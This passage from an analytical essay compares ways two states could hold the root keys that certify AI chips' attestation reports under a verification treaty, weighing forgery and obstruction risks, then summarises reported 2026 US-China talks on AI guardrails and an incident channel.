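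But a single body that holds the whole root key can forge evidence of both violations and compliance. If A's intelligence service recruited the right official, it could fake violations in B's data centre, and if B's service did, it could fake compliant chips. Neither state could do both with a key of its own. A large state could also threaten to withhold the body's funding or refuse visas to its staff.

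The body can reduce the danger from spies by splitting its root key among offices in several countries, with officers of different nationalities. It can also publish its certificates in a log, as A's firm could. Financial pressure is harder to deal with, but contributions paid several years in advance would help the body survive a quarrel. A or B could still bar its staff from the data centres. The body could then still check the chips it had already certified, if they responded, but it could not watch keys being read from new ones.

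A and B would also have to create the body. The IAEA had decades of experience with reactors and inspections, and nobody has comparable experience with AI chips. It might be more realistic for the two states to hold a joint root temporarily and transfer it to a new body later. If the root were a threshold key, they could transfer it by changing who holds the shares, provided each trusted the other to destroy its old ones.

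### A joint threshold key

A joint threshold key lets A and B start without a new institution, and it suits old checking devices that accept only one signature. But each state must accept the other's veto, so if relations break down, neither can certify replacement chips. Uncertified chips would accumulate slowly, though. If B replaced 5 per cent of its 10,000 chips every year, about 1,400 would be uncertified after three years without new certificates, and the other 8,600 could still send valid reports. Inspectors could probably tolerate this for a while if the certificates had no early expiry date. A and B could also avoid this deadlock with the three-of-five rule described earlier, if both trusted N to stay neutral.

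### A root for each state

A and B can get the same protection against invented chips without sharing a key at all. Each keeps its own root and endorses every device, and a report counts only if both endorsements verify:

1. When a chip arrives at B's data centre, engineers from both states connect to it directly and record its public key. The chip signs a fresh random number to show that it has the matching private key.
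2. A's officials certify the public key under A's root. B's officials certify the same key under B's root.
3. The chip attests in the usual way and sends both certificates with its report.
4. Any computer that checks the report rejects it unless the chip's signature and both chains of certificates are valid.

If each chip took two minutes, one joint team could enrol all 10,000 in a little over eight working weeks. The team would also have to enrol the CPUs in B's servers, because the evidence about the AI program comes from them. It should keep the maker's certificate as evidence that each key came from a genuine AI chip, since A's and B's certificates show only that both states saw the key come out of something in the rack.

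Separate roots have the advantages that any list of separate signatures has over a threshold key, including independent software and a visible record of who signed. A and B also need no joint key ceremony, and each can replace its root without the other's help.

Both states endorse the same device key, though, so a copy of that key defeats both endorsements. Simmons avoided this by having each party's unit sign every message, whereas a root key signs only once per device. B's endorsement could even harm B. If A's firm had kept a copy of the device key, it could sign a false report of forbidden training and attach B's own certificate.

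B should therefore endorse only keys that A's firm could not have copied. Caliptra's owner layer provides such a key, because the chip derives it partly from random numbers that B burns in after delivery. The states could also put two security processors beside each AI chip, one from each state, and require both to sign every report. That would restore Simmons's protection, but it would require new hardware. With today's H100s, B would have to accept the risk or rely on other evidence to rebut a forgery.

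The other serious objection is that separate roots make obstruction too easy. A needs B's agreement to revoke a certificate under a threshold key, but with its own root it can withdraw its endorsement of all 10,000 chips on its own in an afternoon. In a crisis, each state might withdraw its endorsements of the other's chips, leaving outsiders with no evidence when they most wanted it.

The chips would keep running, however, and everyone would know which state had withdrawn its endorsement. The treaty could require that state to give its reasons and to keep honouring the endorsement for, say, 60 days, until a joint inspection. It could also hold a state responsible for any gap in the evidence it caused, so that A could not revoke B's certificates and then accuse B of running unverified chips. Third states that found A's reasons unconvincing could keep checking reports against B's certificate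 and the maker's, if they were willing to accept less protection against forgery.

Separate roots therefore look like the best of the six options for A and B when certifying devices. They prevent the same forgeries as a joint key that needs both states, and less can go wrong with them. The case for them is weaker in a treaty with many members, because requiring every member to endorse every chip would give each one a veto. It is also weaker for firmware signatures, which the chip itself checks, because a threshold key may be the only way to share control over them.

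### When B makes the chips

So far the example has assumed that A's firm designed the chips, but a treaty might soon have to cover chips from both sides. BGR quotes an analyst who estimates that about 60 per cent of the leading AI models in China depend on NVIDIA's hardware, and cites a report that Chinese chipmakers wanted to increase the country's output by 200 per cent in 2026. President Trump has acknowledged that China makes chips too, and that it would make its own if the United States stopped selling it chips, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

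Suppose B's firm designs the 10,000 chips in B's data centre and A still inspects them. The maker, its home government and the host are now all on B's side.

| Holder of the root | Can it forge? | Can it block? | Would a third state believe the evidence? | What happens if relations break down? | Can it work on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's firm, B's government or B as host | Yes, it can invent chips that report compliance | Yes | Only if it trusts B | A has no evidence it can use | Yes, if B's chips can attest at all |
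| An international body | Yes, in either direction | Yes | Probably, if the body could examine the chips | As before | Yes, if B discloses how they attest |
| A and B, with a threshold key that needs both | Only together | Either can | Less readily, because B's firm may have copied device keys | Old certificates stay valid | The same |
| A and B, with a root each | Only together | Either can | Less readily, for the same reason | Endorsements last until one state withdraws its own | The same |

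When A's side held the root key for chips in B, A at least had evidence it accepted. If B's side holds the root key, nobody who doubts B will accept the evidence, so A would have to insist on one of the last three arrangements. Copied device keys also become more dangerous to the inspector, because B's firm could have saved the keys at the factory, without B having to open a chip and probe its circuits. A should therefore refuse to endorse any key to which its own inspectors did not contribute random numbers.

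Control of the off-switch also passes to B. B does not have to worry that a foreign designer has built one in, and A cannot control one unless B's firm puts A's public key into the chip, which B would be unlikely to allow without getting something in return.

This may make a bargain easier. B wants a say over the firmware of the chips it buys from A, and A wants evidence from the chips B makes for itself. Under a treaty that covered only A's chips, A would give up control and gain little that it didn't already have. If the treaty covered both firms' chips under the same rules, each state would give up sole control of its own firm's keys and gain a share in the other's. B would also inspect A's data centres under a reciprocal treaty. A is both host and maker there, so B would have the same reasons to insist on its own root.

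### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China are not publicly negotiating anything of this kind. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

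Specialists expected the US-China AI talks to produce a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents, not technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side. Such a channel relies on each government's own reports, so it does not need jointly controlled keys to verify what chips are doing.

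Before the next summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two sides share practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

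On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that neither their content nor a date for negotiating them had been announced. None of these reports mentions custody of keys. Custody would become an issue if the guardrails included a limit on training or use that each side had to verify on the other's chips.
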